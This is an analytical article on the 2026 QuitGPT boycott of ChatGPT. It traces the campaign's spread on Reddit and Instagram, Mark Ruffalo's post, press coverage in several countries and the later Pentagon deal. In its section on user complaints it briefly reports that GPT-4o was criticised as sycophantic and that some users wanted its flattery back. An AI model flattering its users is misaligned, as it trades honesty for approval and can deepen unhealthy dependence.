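Google's chatbot, Gemini, works closely with Gmail and Google Docs. Anthropic's Claude was popular with programmers and writers. Both were easier choices for someone who wanted a product similar to ChatGPT, and the press featured them more prominently than the organizers did. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026), the organizers were directing people to Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. Neither February copy of the site mentions Perplexity, and both put Confer first. The organizers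 may have recommended Perplexity on social media, or the article may have confused their advice with users' own choices.

The one chatbot that the organizers rejected outright in both copies was Grok. In the second they advised against it "for the obvious reasons".

### "Aren't all the AI companies bad?"

Some people immediately asked why the campaign targeted only OpenAI. One reply to Beep's post was just "Google?" Another user added Microsoft, Tesla, Twitter, Nvidia and Nestlé, then suggested that people "forget buying altogether".

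The more serious version of this objection was that OpenAI's competitors worked with the government too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the US government use its models for missile and cyber defense. After Alex Pretti's death, more than 450 technology workers, including employees of Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel any contracts with ICE. The letter shows that some Google employees shared the boycotters' concerns, though it does not prove that Google had such a contract.

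The organizers' list of questions included "Aren't all the AI companies bad? Why ChatGPT?" They answered mainly by pointing to the donations, and their case there was strong because no gift from Anthropic or Google to MAGA Inc. came close to the Brockmans'. They were much less convincing on government work. They mentioned ICE's résumé tool but did not compare it with anything Google or Anthropic supplied, so readers could not tell whether switching to Gemini or Claude meant supporting the government less.

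By about 17 February, the organizers had added a warning about larger companies. In doing so, they conceded much of the objection, especially for Google, which is far larger than OpenAI. The warning also gave people who cared most about government contracts a reason to choose Confer or Lumo.

In their answer about Musk, the organizers conceded that his company was worse but said that hardly anyone used Grok. So they had picked OpenAI because it was well known, had millions of customers who might sympathize with them, and looked vulnerable, not because they thought it was the worst AI company. On that reasoning, moving to Gemini or Claude still served the boycott, even if Google and Anthropic also had government contracts.

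## Early February: how Reddit and Instagram carried the campaign

When QuitGPT's website went online, no later than 3 February, Reddit users were already telling one another that they had left ChatGPT. Reddit users vote posts up or down in forums called subreddits, so a complaint that many readers share rises to the top of the page. The organizers therefore had an audience of dissatisfied customers before they had much of a following. A few days later they found a far larger audience on Instagram, through a post they appear to have shared with the actor Mark Ruffalo.

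### Complaints about GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o

Many of the dissatisfied customers disliked GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. One Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* found it "boring" and compared it to a "corporate bot". Another said it was everything they hated about the two previous versions, "but worse". TechRadar noted that unhappy users are louder than contented ones, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so nobody could tell from a critical thread how most of them felt.

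Some people acted on these complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.2 regressed behavior, bad memory, hallucinates*, a user wrote that the model made things up and lost track of information within a conversation, and added, "I cancelled my subscription, I simply can't use it." Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. Bregman later used that remark in the opening lines of his Guardian article, where it helped make a political boycott look like a sensible consumer choice as well.

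Michelle Kim found that in early February other Reddit users joked about ChatGPT's habit of flattering people and shared a mock invitation to a "Mass Cancellation Party" in San Francisco.

On 29 January OpenAI announced that on 13 February it would retire GPT-4o, a 2024 model that critics had called sycophantic. The angriest users wanted its flattery back, or at least its warmth. Some users had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or a romantic partner. They found GPT-5.2 cold by comparison, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage such relationships, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

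Members of the subreddit r/ChatGPTcomplaints said at the beginning of February that they were canceling en masse, according to CCStartup's *chatgpt gpt 4o users are raging at openai on reddit right now* (2026), a copy of a Mashable article. One of the forum's most upvoted recent posts cursed OpenAI, Altman and everyone else who had "killed" GPT-4o. Another copy of the article, *ChatGPT GPT-4o* (2026), quotes a reply: "I hope they crash and burn."

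*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026) quotes two users of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit for people in relationships with chatbots. One described saying goodbye to a companion called Avery and then canceling. The other, who was thinking of canceling, wrote that "4o was the only reason I kept paying for it". Neither mentioned Trump or ICE in the quoted passages.

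These users had some reason to think that OpenAI would give in. They had protested when the company removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and within days Altman restored it for paying customers. This time they sent thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman on 6 February, and 20,500 people signed a petition. On 10 February a group of users formally launched their own campaign. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long the model would last and of giving too little notice.

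The day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the blogger The Cynical Nerd (2026) reported Reddit threads calling for mass cancellations and a 60,000-character conspiracy theory blaming Microsoft. The blogger was unsympathetic, arguing that GPT-4o was more than 20 months old and that AI companies routinely withdraw old models.

The remaining GPT-4o users were a small share of ChatGPT's users, but they were unusually valuable to OpenAI because nearly all of them paid for a subscription. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. The company said that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of its weekly users, the number would be closer to 800,000. Members of r/ChatGPTcomplaints thought the official percentage was too low. If 100,000 subscribers had canceled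 a $20 plan, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month.

OpenAI announced the model's retirement one day after the Department of Homeland Security revealed ICE's résumé tool, and withdrew the model three days after Kim's article on the boycott. A count of all subscriptions canceled in those two weeks would combine cancellations over the retirement with those from the boycott, which makes it harder to measure what QuitGPT achieved.

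The two groups also made poor allies. QuitGPT's website included a 37,000-member Reddit community for people dating ChatGPT in its list of harms, as an example of emotional dependence. The description fits r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Members who followed a link to the boycott could have found their own relationships listed as a reason to join it. Some GPT-4o users were angry with OpenAI but still paying for its API, which they were using to try to rebuild their companions.

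Tom's Guide correctly told readers that QuitGPT was a political and ethical protest that had not grown out of GPT-4o's retirement. But people browsing Reddit in early February would have come across both QuitGPT and the protest against that retirement, often in the same week and with the same advice to cancel ChatGPT.

### Alfred Stephen and the Reddit post

People had begun connecting the Brockmans' gift with their own subscriptions before QuitGPT existed. By 12 January, someone had shared an SFGATE article, *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, on the Fediverse, the network of independently run social sites that includes Lemmy. The person wrote that it was time to cancel ChatGPT, Copilot or Microsoft 365, and that large donations to Republicans needed to have "hard consequences". For readers who could not give up Microsoft 365, the post linked to instructions for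 switching to a version without AI.

QuitGPT's founders gave an existing idea a name and a website that people could share. They also left out Microsoft, whose office software is much harder to give up than a chatbot.

Alfred Stephen, the freelance developer who told OpenAI not to "support the fascist regime", learned about the campaign from a Reddit post. According to Kim, he was by then dissatisfied with ChatGPT and trying other chatbots. The news of Brockman's donation was "the straw that broke the camel's back", a remark Mane also quotes in *Here's Why 'QuitGPT' Campaign is Trending*. Stephen canceled before Kim's article came out on 10 February.

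It is hard to say how much QuitGPT contributed to this. Stephen was testing competitors and might have left within a few months anyway if he had found one he preferred. The Reddit post gave him a reason to leave at once. His answer to OpenAI's exit survey was entirely political, so an analyst reading it would not have known that a better product might have kept him. An analyst could just as easily miss a political motive, since a customer who was furious about the donation could have ticked a box about quality because it was quicker.

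Stephen, who came from Singapore, was also far from the actions of Trump's immigration agents that had helped prompt the boycott. Canceling was one of the few ways he could make an American company notice his objection. The organizers had invited "people around the world" to quit, and on Reddit they could reach those people without translating anything or setting up local groups.

Some people, such as the user who said goodbye to Avery, cancelled for clearly political or clearly product reasons, but many probably had both, like Stephen. People rarely give up a tool they are happy with over a donation, particularly if they have to learn a new one. They are much easier to persuade when the tool already annoys them.

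### Lemmy, X and Bluesky

On Lemmy, Beep's post about the campaign received about 1,190 votes, a large number for a forum with 3,670 daily users. Beep used the headline of Kim's article as the title but linked to quitgpt.org, so readers who expected a news story landed on the campaign's page, with its sign-up form.

The objections in the replies came from people who wanted to go further. The comment about Google got 18 votes. One user had suggested buying nothing at all. When another teased them with a version of the slogan about owning nothing and being happy, they answered that they would own their "self-hosted open-sourced software and data". Few of ChatGPT's ordinary customers could have set up such a replacement themselves.

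By 17 February, supporters were using the QuitGPT tag on Instagram, X and Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Many posted screenshots of their canceled subscriptions, according to *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026) in Financial News, a South Korean business newspaper.

A screenshot of a cancellation is better evidence than a promise to cancel, because the person has usually had to cancel to get it. It also shows friends that the process is quick. But it doesn't show why someone left, it is easy to copy or fake, and the person can resubscribe the next day. Anyone could use the hashtag, including people who were upset about GPT-5.2. Nobody appears to have counted the screenshots, and a count would at best give a minimum for the number of cancellations.

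### The Instagram post

The Instagram post that made QuitGPT famous went up on 8 February. Instagram encodes the publication time in the characters at the end of a post's web address, and the address Bregman linked when he named Ruffalo decodes to that date. Waghela (2026) discussed the actor's Instagram images the next day in *Mark Ruffalo vs. OpenAI*.

The caption began with the slogan that ChatGPT's president was Trump's biggest donor and a call to boycott. It then told "every artist who wants to fight back against AI and stand with Minneapolis" that this was their chance, and gave the website's address. Rude Vulture's *Mark Ruffalo Wants You To Boycott ChatGPT* also quotes the line "Their tech powers ICE", which Mane does not include in the caption. The line may have been in the images.

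The organizers asked artists to perform skits, write songs, record TikTok videos and host parties, so that the message would stand out from "AI slop", or low-quality material made with AI. Artists were a clever choice of audience because even those who hated AI and had no ChatGPT subscription to cancel could make something that persuaded a subscriber to leave.

It also blurred what the campaign was about. Artists who wanted to "fight back against AI" would have arrived at a page that recommended other chatbots, and the organizers later told Psst.org, in *Raving Against the Machine*, "we are not an anti-AI movement".

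The caption linked the shootings in Minneapolis to ChatGPT without explaining the connection. The website qualified the claim about "Trump's biggest donor", but people who saw only the Instagram post did not see the qualification. Financial News quoted the post in translation as calling Brockman "one of Trump's biggest donors", which is more accurate than the original.

Ruffalo also recommended Lumo and DuckDuckGo as replacements, writing that other chat apps were as good, cheaper or more private and "don't fund evil in the world". DuckDuckGo was an awkward suggestion because its chat service offers models from several companies, including OpenAI. Rude Vulture reported that these remarks received more than 40,000 likes.

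Reddit users then took up the remarks. The Express Tribune's *Mark Ruffalo backs QuitGPT movement urging boycott of ChatGPT* (2026), published in Pakistan on 12 February, quoted the title of a thread on r/Fauxmoi, a celebrity gossip forum, about the "debates in the replies to mark ruffalo's comment". The newspaper reported that some fans praised him for taking a stand, while others questioned an entertainer's involvement in an argument over technology and politics. Through r/Fauxmoi, the boycott reached people who had no particular interest in GPT-5.2.

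### One post on two accounts

Some journalists attributed the huge Instagram post to the campaign and others attributed it to Ruffalo. They were almost certainly describing the same one.

Instagram lets two accounts publish a joint post, which appears on both profiles and to both sets of followers, with a single set of likes and comments. Mane wrote that the QuitGPT page was "in conjunction with actor-activist Mark Ruffalo", which sounds like a slightly muddled description of such a post. Mane also quoted the slogan from the campaign's caption, while Rude Vulture and Financial News attributed nearly the same sentences to Ruffalo, which supports this reading. So do the reported like counts, which form a steadily rising series regardless of which account the reporter named.

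| When reported | Reported by | Account named | Views | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Kim | QuitGPT | over 36 million | 1.3 million |
| After 10 February | Mane | QuitGPT with Ruffalo | not given | 1.5 million |
| 18 February | Financial News | Ruffalo | over 40 million | over 2 million |

There is no good reason to think that a second post produced any of the figures in the table. For that to be true, two posts with almost the same text would each have had to draw tens of millions of views within days. The Express Tribune and Tom's Guide wrote of Ruffalo's "posts" in the plural, so he may well have promoted the campaign elsewhere too.

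A joint post would also explain how a campaign barely two weeks old became so visible. Ruffalo had tens of millions of followers across his social media accounts, according to Tom's Guide, and most of the initial audience for the organizers' text and website came through him.

If the post went up on 8 February, it gained its first 36 million views in about two days and about 4 million more in the following eight days. Kim's article appeared at the end of the rapid early growth, so the press cannot have caused it.

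Likes rose by about half between 10 and 18 February, while views rose by only about a tenth. The figure of "over 40 million" views was probably loose, and the true count higher. Otherwise, late viewers would have been far more likely than early ones to press the like button, which is hard to believe.

### Forty million views and how many people

A platform counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, whether or not the person reads it, agrees with it or even notices it. Someone who scrolled past the boycott post in the morning, saw it again in the evening and then opened it when a friend sent it would have added three views.

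The 36 million and 40 million figures are view counts for the same post on different days, so the later figure already includes the earlier one and they cannot be added together. Adding the views of two different posts would not give a number of people either, since someone who follows both QuitGPT and Ruffalo would probably have seen both.

Likes give a more useful minimum. An account can like a post only once, so more than 2 million likes means that at least about 2 million accounts saw it. The maximum is the number of views, a little over 40 million. If the post reached 20 million people, each saw it about twice on average. That is quite possible, but the public figures do not establish it.

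Instagram gives account holders a separate estimate of how many different accounts saw a post. The organizers could have published that estimate, which would have been a much better measure of how many people they reached, but they cited views when they described their success to Psst.org.

The campaigners also said that they "made an Instagram post or two" and that "the first one got 20 million views". If they meant the post with Ruffalo, they gave barely half the number that Kim had reported, which would be an odd mistake because they had every reason to advertise their reach. They may have remembered an early count, from before it reached 36 million, or they may have meant a different post, published before 8 February. The second explanation fits the word "first" slightly better, but they gave neither a date nor a link. If they did mean a different post, QuitGPT had two very successful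 posts, with at least 60 million views between them and an unknown overlap in their audiences.

The organizers said the response shocked them. It led them to put much of their early effort into social media, which they credited with the campaign's early growth. They also chose a lighter style than most political campaigns, telling Psst.org, "We literally put memes on our page."

Their explanation for the growth is plausible, because the post gained most of its views before the main press coverage. But it leaves out Reddit, where people such as Stephen heard about the boycott when they were already thinking of leaving. Each of those readers probably helped the campaign more than an average Instagram viewer, who might have used ChatGPT for free or not at all. Only a small fraction of the people who saw the post ever signed up on the website.

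The emphasis on social media also had a drawback. It encouraged the organizers to write messages that people would share, and a short, angry slogan spreads further than one that includes the dates and exceptions.

### Other well-known supporters

By 18 February, Financial News had listed three more public supporters: Scott Galloway, Rutger Bregman and Braeckley Thornton, whom it described as an actor and digital producer. Galloway's support was less surprising than Ruffalo's because Galloway's video had helped inspire the campaign. Bregman later became one of the campaign's most energetic advocates, publishing a LinkedIn post in late February and a Guardian article on 4 March.

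The organizers later added two Democratic politicians from New York, former congressman Jamaal Bowman and former mayor Bill de Blasio. They did not tell Psst.org when either man joined or what he did, so it is unclear whether they were involved in early February. The organizers also did not claim that any of these supporters drew as large a response as the post with Ruffalo.

Katy Perry's support for the boycott is more doubtful. Bregman wrote that the singer, along with Ruffalo, had backed QuitGPT. On 28 February she posted a screenshot on X of herself subscribing to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's chatbot, with the word "done". IBTimes UK's *Katy Perry Shows Support for Anthropic as It Faces US Government Ban* (2026) treated the post as support for Anthropic in its dispute with the Trump administration. According to Briefly's *Katy Perry shares Claude Pro subscription screenshot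 with heart*, she had chosen an annual plan for $214.99 and drawn a heart around the billing options, and the post received 2.8 million views and 21,000 likes within hours.

The post didn't mention QuitGPT, Brockman's donation or ChatGPT, and a person can subscribe to Claude without canceling anything. Perry did what the organizers wanted ChatGPT's customers to do after canceling, but she did it three weeks after Ruffalo's post and in response to different news.

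## 10 to 28 February: how the press took up the story in several countries

When MIT Technology Review published Michelle Kim's article on 10 February, the Instagram post with Ruffalo already had more than 36 million views, but hardly any journalists had looked into who was behind it. Kim did most of the original reporting on QuitGPT that month. Writers in the United States, Pakistan, India and South Korea then relied largely on her article, the campaign's website and the Instagram post.

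### Before 10 February

National reporters covered Scott Galloway's campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, before they covered QuitGPT. On 7 February Juliana Kim (2026) interviewed four participants for NPR, the US public radio network, in *DVDs and public transit*. One of them, Lisa Shannon of Portland, Oregon, was avoiding ChatGPT, HBO Max and Uber, and planned to continue until immigration enforcement changed. The article did not mention QuitGPT. Some people were leaving ChatGPT over ICE through Galloway's campaign, so February's political cancellations cannot all be attributed to QuitGPT.

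NPR also spoke to Lucy Atkinson, who teaches advertising and public relations at the University of Texas at Austin. She said that consumer strikes work best when people have viable alternatives, and that giving up Big Tech altogether would be very hard. She added that in most boycotts, companies suffer more from damage to their reputation than from lost short-term profits. She was discussing Galloway's long list of companies, but her point about alternatives suggests that QuitGPT's narrower boycott had an advantage, since ChatGPT is much easier to replace than Amazon.

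The earliest article about QuitGPT itself seems to be one Waghela wrote for an entertainment blog on 9 February. It was mostly commentary on Ruffalo, whom Waghela presented as continuing the Hollywood strikes of 2023. He wrote that more than 200,000 people had joined in the first week, without giving a source. He also listed "surveillance/hiring" as the government's uses of GPT-4, although the federal inventory supports only the hiring part.

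### What Michelle Kim found out

Michelle Kim spoke to Alfred Stephen, the developer who had canceled; Simon Rosenblum-Larson, an activist in the campaign; an anonymous organizer; and Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University. She established roughly who had started QuitGPT, when, and what had inspired them. She attributed the figure of 17,000 sign-ups to the organizers and wrote that it was unclear how many people had joined the boycott.

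OpenAI did not respond to her. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site that closely paraphrased her article in *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder’s shocking donation*, reported that the employees she contacted were not familiar with the campaign. This suggests that the very popular Instagram post had drawn little notice inside the company, although those employees may not have been typical.

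Kim wrote that ICE's résumé tool ran on "ChatGPT-4", but the inventory named GPT-4. This minor error helps to show who copied whom. Attack of the Fanboy and Mane, who both credited her magazine, repeated it. So did Geo News (2026), a Pakistani broadcaster's site, which credited nobody. Geo News could have made the same mistake independently, but its article contains little that Kim had not already reported.

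The number of supporters an article reported is another clue to its source. Writers who relied on Kim generally gave 17,000, while those who visited quitgpt.org gave 700,000, a campaign total that also counted shares on social media. Tom's Guide printed both "tens of thousands" and 700,000 in the same paragraph without explaining the difference.

### Politics, celebrity and consumer advice

Futurism, one of the American sites that followed, acknowledged that it was drawing on MIT Technology Review's reporting. It added the larger total and several of the organizers' accusations from the website, and put the boycott in the context of Sam Altman's closeness to the Trump administration. Altman had gone to the White House days after Trump's inauguration in 2025 for the announcement of a $500 billion AI infrastructure project.

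The conservative site Townhall had covered the boycott a day earlier, on 12 February, in *Democrats Boycotting OpenAI Over Support for Trump* (2026). The headline is more partisan than the article, which does not mention Democrats. The article repeats the campaign's case at length, without mockery, and refers to FedScoop's reporting on the résumé tool. The boycott's founders were left-leaning activists, not a party organization, and nobody had surveyed the people who signed up, though the headline was a reasonable guess about the politics of people who wanted OpenAI's executives to stop giving to Republicans.

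The two consumer technology sites focused more on whether ordinary customers would leave. TechRadar argued that giving up ChatGPT is harder than switching brands of drink or sneaker, because many people have built it into their work and private lives. Tom's Guide warned that "loud doesn't always equal large" and asked whether ChatGPT was still worth paying for. Both articles are more skeptical of the campaign's size than most of the coverage, and neither contains an interview.

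Jada Corey covered the story for student readers on 15 February. In *AI and Politics*, Corey (2026) treated the boycott as one example of consumers learning where companies and celebrities stood politically. She also discussed support for Trump's new savings accounts for children, including a $6.25 billion pledge from Michael and Susan Dell, and wrote that such gifts had surprised many Black consumers in particular.

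Black Enterprise's *OpenAI President Exposed As Mega MAGA Donor* draws on The Verge's report about the donation, a LinkedIn video by Rutger Bregman and a video by the influencer Blakely Neiman Thornton, but not on Michelle Kim. It describes "a growing call" to cancel ChatGPT but never names QuitGPT. Bregman recommended Confer, Alpine and Lumo, the same three little-known alternatives that QuitGPT's organizers had listed on their site by 17 February, so readers could follow the campaign's advice without having heard of it.

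Large general and business outlets continued to favor Galloway over QuitGPT. On 28 February, three weeks after NPR's article, Stoller profiled Resist and Unsubscribe for Fortune. Galloway was probably the easier story because he was famous and willing to be interviewed, while some of QuitGPT's organizers would not give their names.

### Pakistan and India

The story reached Pakistan within two days of Michelle Kim's article. On 12 February, Geo News published a short digest with no named interviewees and nothing about Pakistani users. Geo News did note, as many others did not, that there was no confirmed data on how many people had canceled. This is more precise than saying that nobody knew how many had joined, since people could join without having a subscription.

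The Express Tribune ran its article the same day under "Pop Culture & Art", with Ruffalo as the subject. It reported that he objected to political donations by people connected with OpenAI, but did not say who had received the money or mention Trump, ICE or Minneapolis. It called the donations "alleged", and Tom's Guide wrote that a "widely shared claim" alleged one. Both were hedging about the best-documented fact in the dispute, which anyone could check in the FEC filing.

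In India, Analytics Insight's *AI Outrage Sparks ‘QuitGPT’ Movement as Users Ditch ChatGPT Paid Plans* gave the organizers' figure of 17,000 and traced the campaign to Galloway's video, as Kim had. It described the supporters as labor advocates, young activists, technology workers and climate organizers, citing only "reports".

### One correspondent and several Korean newspapers

South Korea had the most coverage outside the United States, but most of it probably came from one reporter. Kwon Young-jeon, the San Francisco correspondent of the news agency Yonhap, wrote about the boycott on 17 February. Yonhap was the first Korean outlet to cover it, according to Ground News' *The Chatgpt Boycott Movement Spreads in the Us* (2026), a page that collects articles on the same event. Digital Daily then described the boycott as part of a trend of people shopping according to their values.

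Financial News and Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI executives make large donations to Trump-supporting SuperPACs* also covered the boycott, naming the same supporters and giving the same Instagram figures and almost the same quotations. Choi's shorter article in the Korea Economic Daily, *"I don't want to bankroll Trump"… 'QuitGPT' spreads in the US*, and Financial News both cite an unusual source, "the IT industry on the 17th (local time)", the day Yonhap's report appeared. These articles do not independently confirm one another, though reprinting agency reports is a common and acceptable newspaper practice.

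The Korean articles did add some facts, including newer Instagram counts. Financial News reported an estimate by the research firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026. This is almost certainly the source of the drop from 69 to 45 percent that Bregman cited in late February, though he left out that the figures covered only mobile use in the US. In the post quoted by Black Enterprise, he had given a drop from 87 to 65 percent, which must come from a different measure of the market.

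Asia Business Daily came closest to a local angle when it reported in a photo caption that ChatGPT's weekly users in South Korea had quadrupled in a year and its paying subscribers there had more than tripled. Many Korean readers therefore had a subscription to cancel, but none of these newspapers quoted one who had cancelled. Choi's headline puts "I don't want to bankroll Trump" in quotation marks, but nobody in the article says it.

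### Europe, Latin America and Japan

February coverage in German, French, Spanish or Japanese is hard to find. Euronews (2026) reported on the boycott on 2 March, after the Pentagon deal had given European editors a larger story. The Saudi newspaper Okaz also published its article after the deal. Earlier reports may exist, especially in Dutch, since Bregman is well known in the Netherlands. But Bregman wrote in his March article, published in the Irish Examiner as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, that it was "time for Europeans to join", so he evidently did not think many had joined yet.

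The foreign coverage in February shows that people abroad could read about QuitGPT, but it doesn't show that the boycott had spread to their countries. The articles from Pakistan, India and South Korea described an American protest against an American company and included no interviews with local participants. The only boycotter outside the United States quoted by name was Stephen, in Singapore, whom Michelle Kim had found for an American magazine.

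### How the details changed

Some of the mistakes came from cutting Kim's article short. She began with Stephen, who had subscribed to ChatGPT in September, disliked its coding and its "gushing, meandering replies", and then found QuitGPT through Reddit. The AI Report's *Freelance Developer Launches 'QuitGPT' Campaign Against ChatGPT Subscriptions* presents him as the founder. The summary ends by noting that its source material did not cover the campaign's scale. The person or program that produced it had probably seen only the first few paragraphs and guessed that Stephen had started the boycott because he appeared first.

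That summary also leaves out the donation and attributes the whole campaign to dissatisfaction with the product. Futurism kept Stephen's anger about the donation but dropped his complaints about ChatGPT. Someone who read only one version would have learned half of his reasons, and the two halves support very different explanations of the boycott.

Fisher's comments also changed as other outlets repeated them. She had told Kim that a wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, but that consumers might create a "pressure point" if enough of them used their money politically. Mane began with her doubts, writing that such campaigns rarely succeed, while Attack of the Fanboy first reported that this sort of action "could actually work". Geo News attributed a similar opinion to unnamed "experts", although it probably came from one sociologist, Fisher.

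Some outlets also reported a sarcastic joke about a "Mass Cancellation Party" in San Francisco as a real plan. Mane and Attack of the Fanboy said Reddit users were planning the party. Okaz was still saying so after the Pentagon deal, weeks after the joke.

Corey made a more serious mistake by combining two separate facts. She wrote that ICE was reportedly using tools "from OpenAI and Palantir" to find people for deportation by extracting addresses from warrants. That describes Palantir's ELITE, which FedScoop did not connect with OpenAI. Her version portrayed OpenAI as a participant in arrests, close to what many readers would have inferred from Ruffalo's "their tech powers ICE".

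Translation caused other changes. The organizers had written that they wanted to send a signal to "ICE enablers". In the English version of Asia Business Daily's article, which the newspaper says it translated with AI, the signal is for people "turning a blind eye to ICE's illegal activities". The original wording accused executives of helping the agency and did not call its activities illegal. Blakely Thornton's first name became "Braeckley" in one newspaper's translation from Korean and "Brakeley" in the other's. Both called him an actor and digital producer, while Black Enterprise had called him a social media influencer.

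Asia Business Daily also mixed up the channels through which people had joined. It reported in a subheading that more than 700,000 users had declared a boycott "on social media", but in the article that they had done so through the website. Financial News correctly reported that people had used both.

The campaign's purpose could also vary between reports. AINews International's *Mark Ruffalo Joins QuitGPT Campaign* (2026) describes a protest against AI's harm to writers and actors through lost jobs and the use of copyrighted work. It mentions Trump and ICE only near the end, as an additional reason for Ruffalo's support. The organizers' appeal to artists had partly encouraged this reading, but their demands did not mention copyright or jobs.

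Writers disagreed most often about when the campaign began and why. MediaPost's columnist wrote that Galloway and Kara Swisher had "amplified" QuitGPT through Resist and Unsubscribe, which implies that QuitGPT came first. In Kim's account, Galloway's video came first. After the Pentagon deal, some publications gave a different cause for the boycott and omitted the original one. They included *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, and *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), a news item from the university VU Amsterdam.

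| Published | Source | When or why the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Michelle Kim | Late January |
| 12 February | Geo News and Townhall | Early February |
| 1 March | OECD | As a protest against the Pentagon deal |
| 9 March | VU Amsterdam | After OpenAI began cooperating with the US government |
| 22 April | The New Arab | Gaining momentum since the start of January |

"Early February" is a minor error, since that is when most people first saw the campaign. The OECD entry is much less accurate because it presents 1.5 million people as protesting against the Pentagon deal. The campaign's total had already reached about 700,000 by 12 February, more than two weeks before OpenAI announced the deal, so nearly half of the 1.5 million must have been protesting about something else. The VU Amsterdam item is vaguer. Its word "cooperating" could refer to the résumé tool as well as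 the Pentagon, but the item omits the Brockmans' donation.

### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI made no known public comment on QuitGPT in February. Before Michelle Kim asked for comment, NPR had received no response from the companies on Galloway's list, which included OpenAI. TechRadar later reported that OpenAI still had not responded publicly. Brockman had defended his donations when Wired interviewed him, but he was answering about his politics, not the boycott. Everything PR News quoted a later statement that OpenAI itself had not given to any super PAC.

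OpenAI's choice to stay quiet was reasonable, because a reply would have given journalists a new reason to write about the boycott, and discussing the donation would have reminded customers of it. Waghela had predicted on 9 February that OpenAI would publish a voluntary transparency report within two weeks to limit the damage, but there is no sign that it did.

OpenAI's silence also made the coverage more one-sided. The company could have pointed out that the inventory entry concerned job applicants, or that the money had come from a married couple, not from the company. Few of the writers who repeated the story checked these points. Only OpenAI knew how many subscribers had canceled, and it published no figure, so journalists who wanted a number had to use the organizers'.

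## Late February and after: the Pentagon deal and the second wave

On 25 February 2026, Rutger Bregman urged people on LinkedIn to leave ChatGPT. Most of his reasons were the ones QuitGPT's organizers had been giving for weeks, but he also criticized OpenAI's military work. OpenAI had won a $200 million Pentagon contract, he wrote, and "apparently has no problems with mass surveillance and killer drones". He contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which refused to build such things. He did not mention that Anthropic had its own $200 million Pentagon contract, which Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reported a few days later.

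Two days after Bregman's post, OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon, and calls to cancel ChatGPT spread far beyond the people who had been angry about Greg Brockman's donation.

### Bregman's argument and its critics

NickLaing (2026) shared the LinkedIn post the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, he suggested that even a 5 percent chance of harming or reforming OpenAI might justify some effort or funding.

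Bregman had written that successful boycotts have a single target that is both symbolically powerful and vulnerable. In response to the complaint that Montgomery was Bregman's only example, NickLaing said that activists generally agree on the value of picking one thing to win. A commenter replied that activists have incentives to believe this whether or not it is true. NickLaing conceded that calling the case "strong" might have been going too far, and his post's title now calls it "decent".

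Bregman expanded his argument in an article The Guardian published on 4 March. He now argued that effective boycotts are narrow and easy. He added two successes, the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, and two failures, #DeleteFacebook and the periodic calls to boycott Amazon. According to Bregman, those failed because participants had to give up too much. He wrote that leaving Facebook meant losing family photos and community groups, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber could cancel in ten seconds and find an equally good chatbot.

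The failures improve the argument, because a rule about what makes boycotts work has to explain the ones that didn't. The successes fit the rule less neatly. Montgomery's Black residents had a narrow target, but it was hard to walk or drive to work for 381 days. They ended the boycott after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregation on the city's buses, so it is hard to say how much the boycott achieved alone. Nestlé sold many products, and campaigners needed seven years to get the company to promise changes in how it marketed baby formula.

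Bud Light is the closest match. Conservative drinkers gave up one beer after the brand worked with a transgender influencer, and they could easily switch to another. Bud Light lost its place as the best-selling beer in the United States, which is good evidence that a narrow, easy boycott can reduce a company's sales. But Bregman chose his examples knowing how they had ended, and he did not look for narrow, easy boycotts that had failed.

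He also exaggerated in places. He called Brockman Trump's largest donor "of the last cycle", though Elon Musk spent far more in 2024. He described OpenAI as a company in decline, but its annualized revenue rose from $21.4 billion to $25 billion in the two months to the end of February, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

### 26 to 28 February

The Pentagon had told AI companies that it would sign only contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified military networks under contracts that ruled out two uses, and the Pentagon wanted those exceptions removed.

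On Thursday 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Department of Defense use the company's AI for two purposes. He gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. The first purpose was mass surveillance of Americans. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. He did not oppose these on principle, but thought current AI was too unreliable to control them.

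The Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, or to label it a "supply chain risk", a term the government had reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential and the other as a danger. Anthropic had until Friday to comply, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

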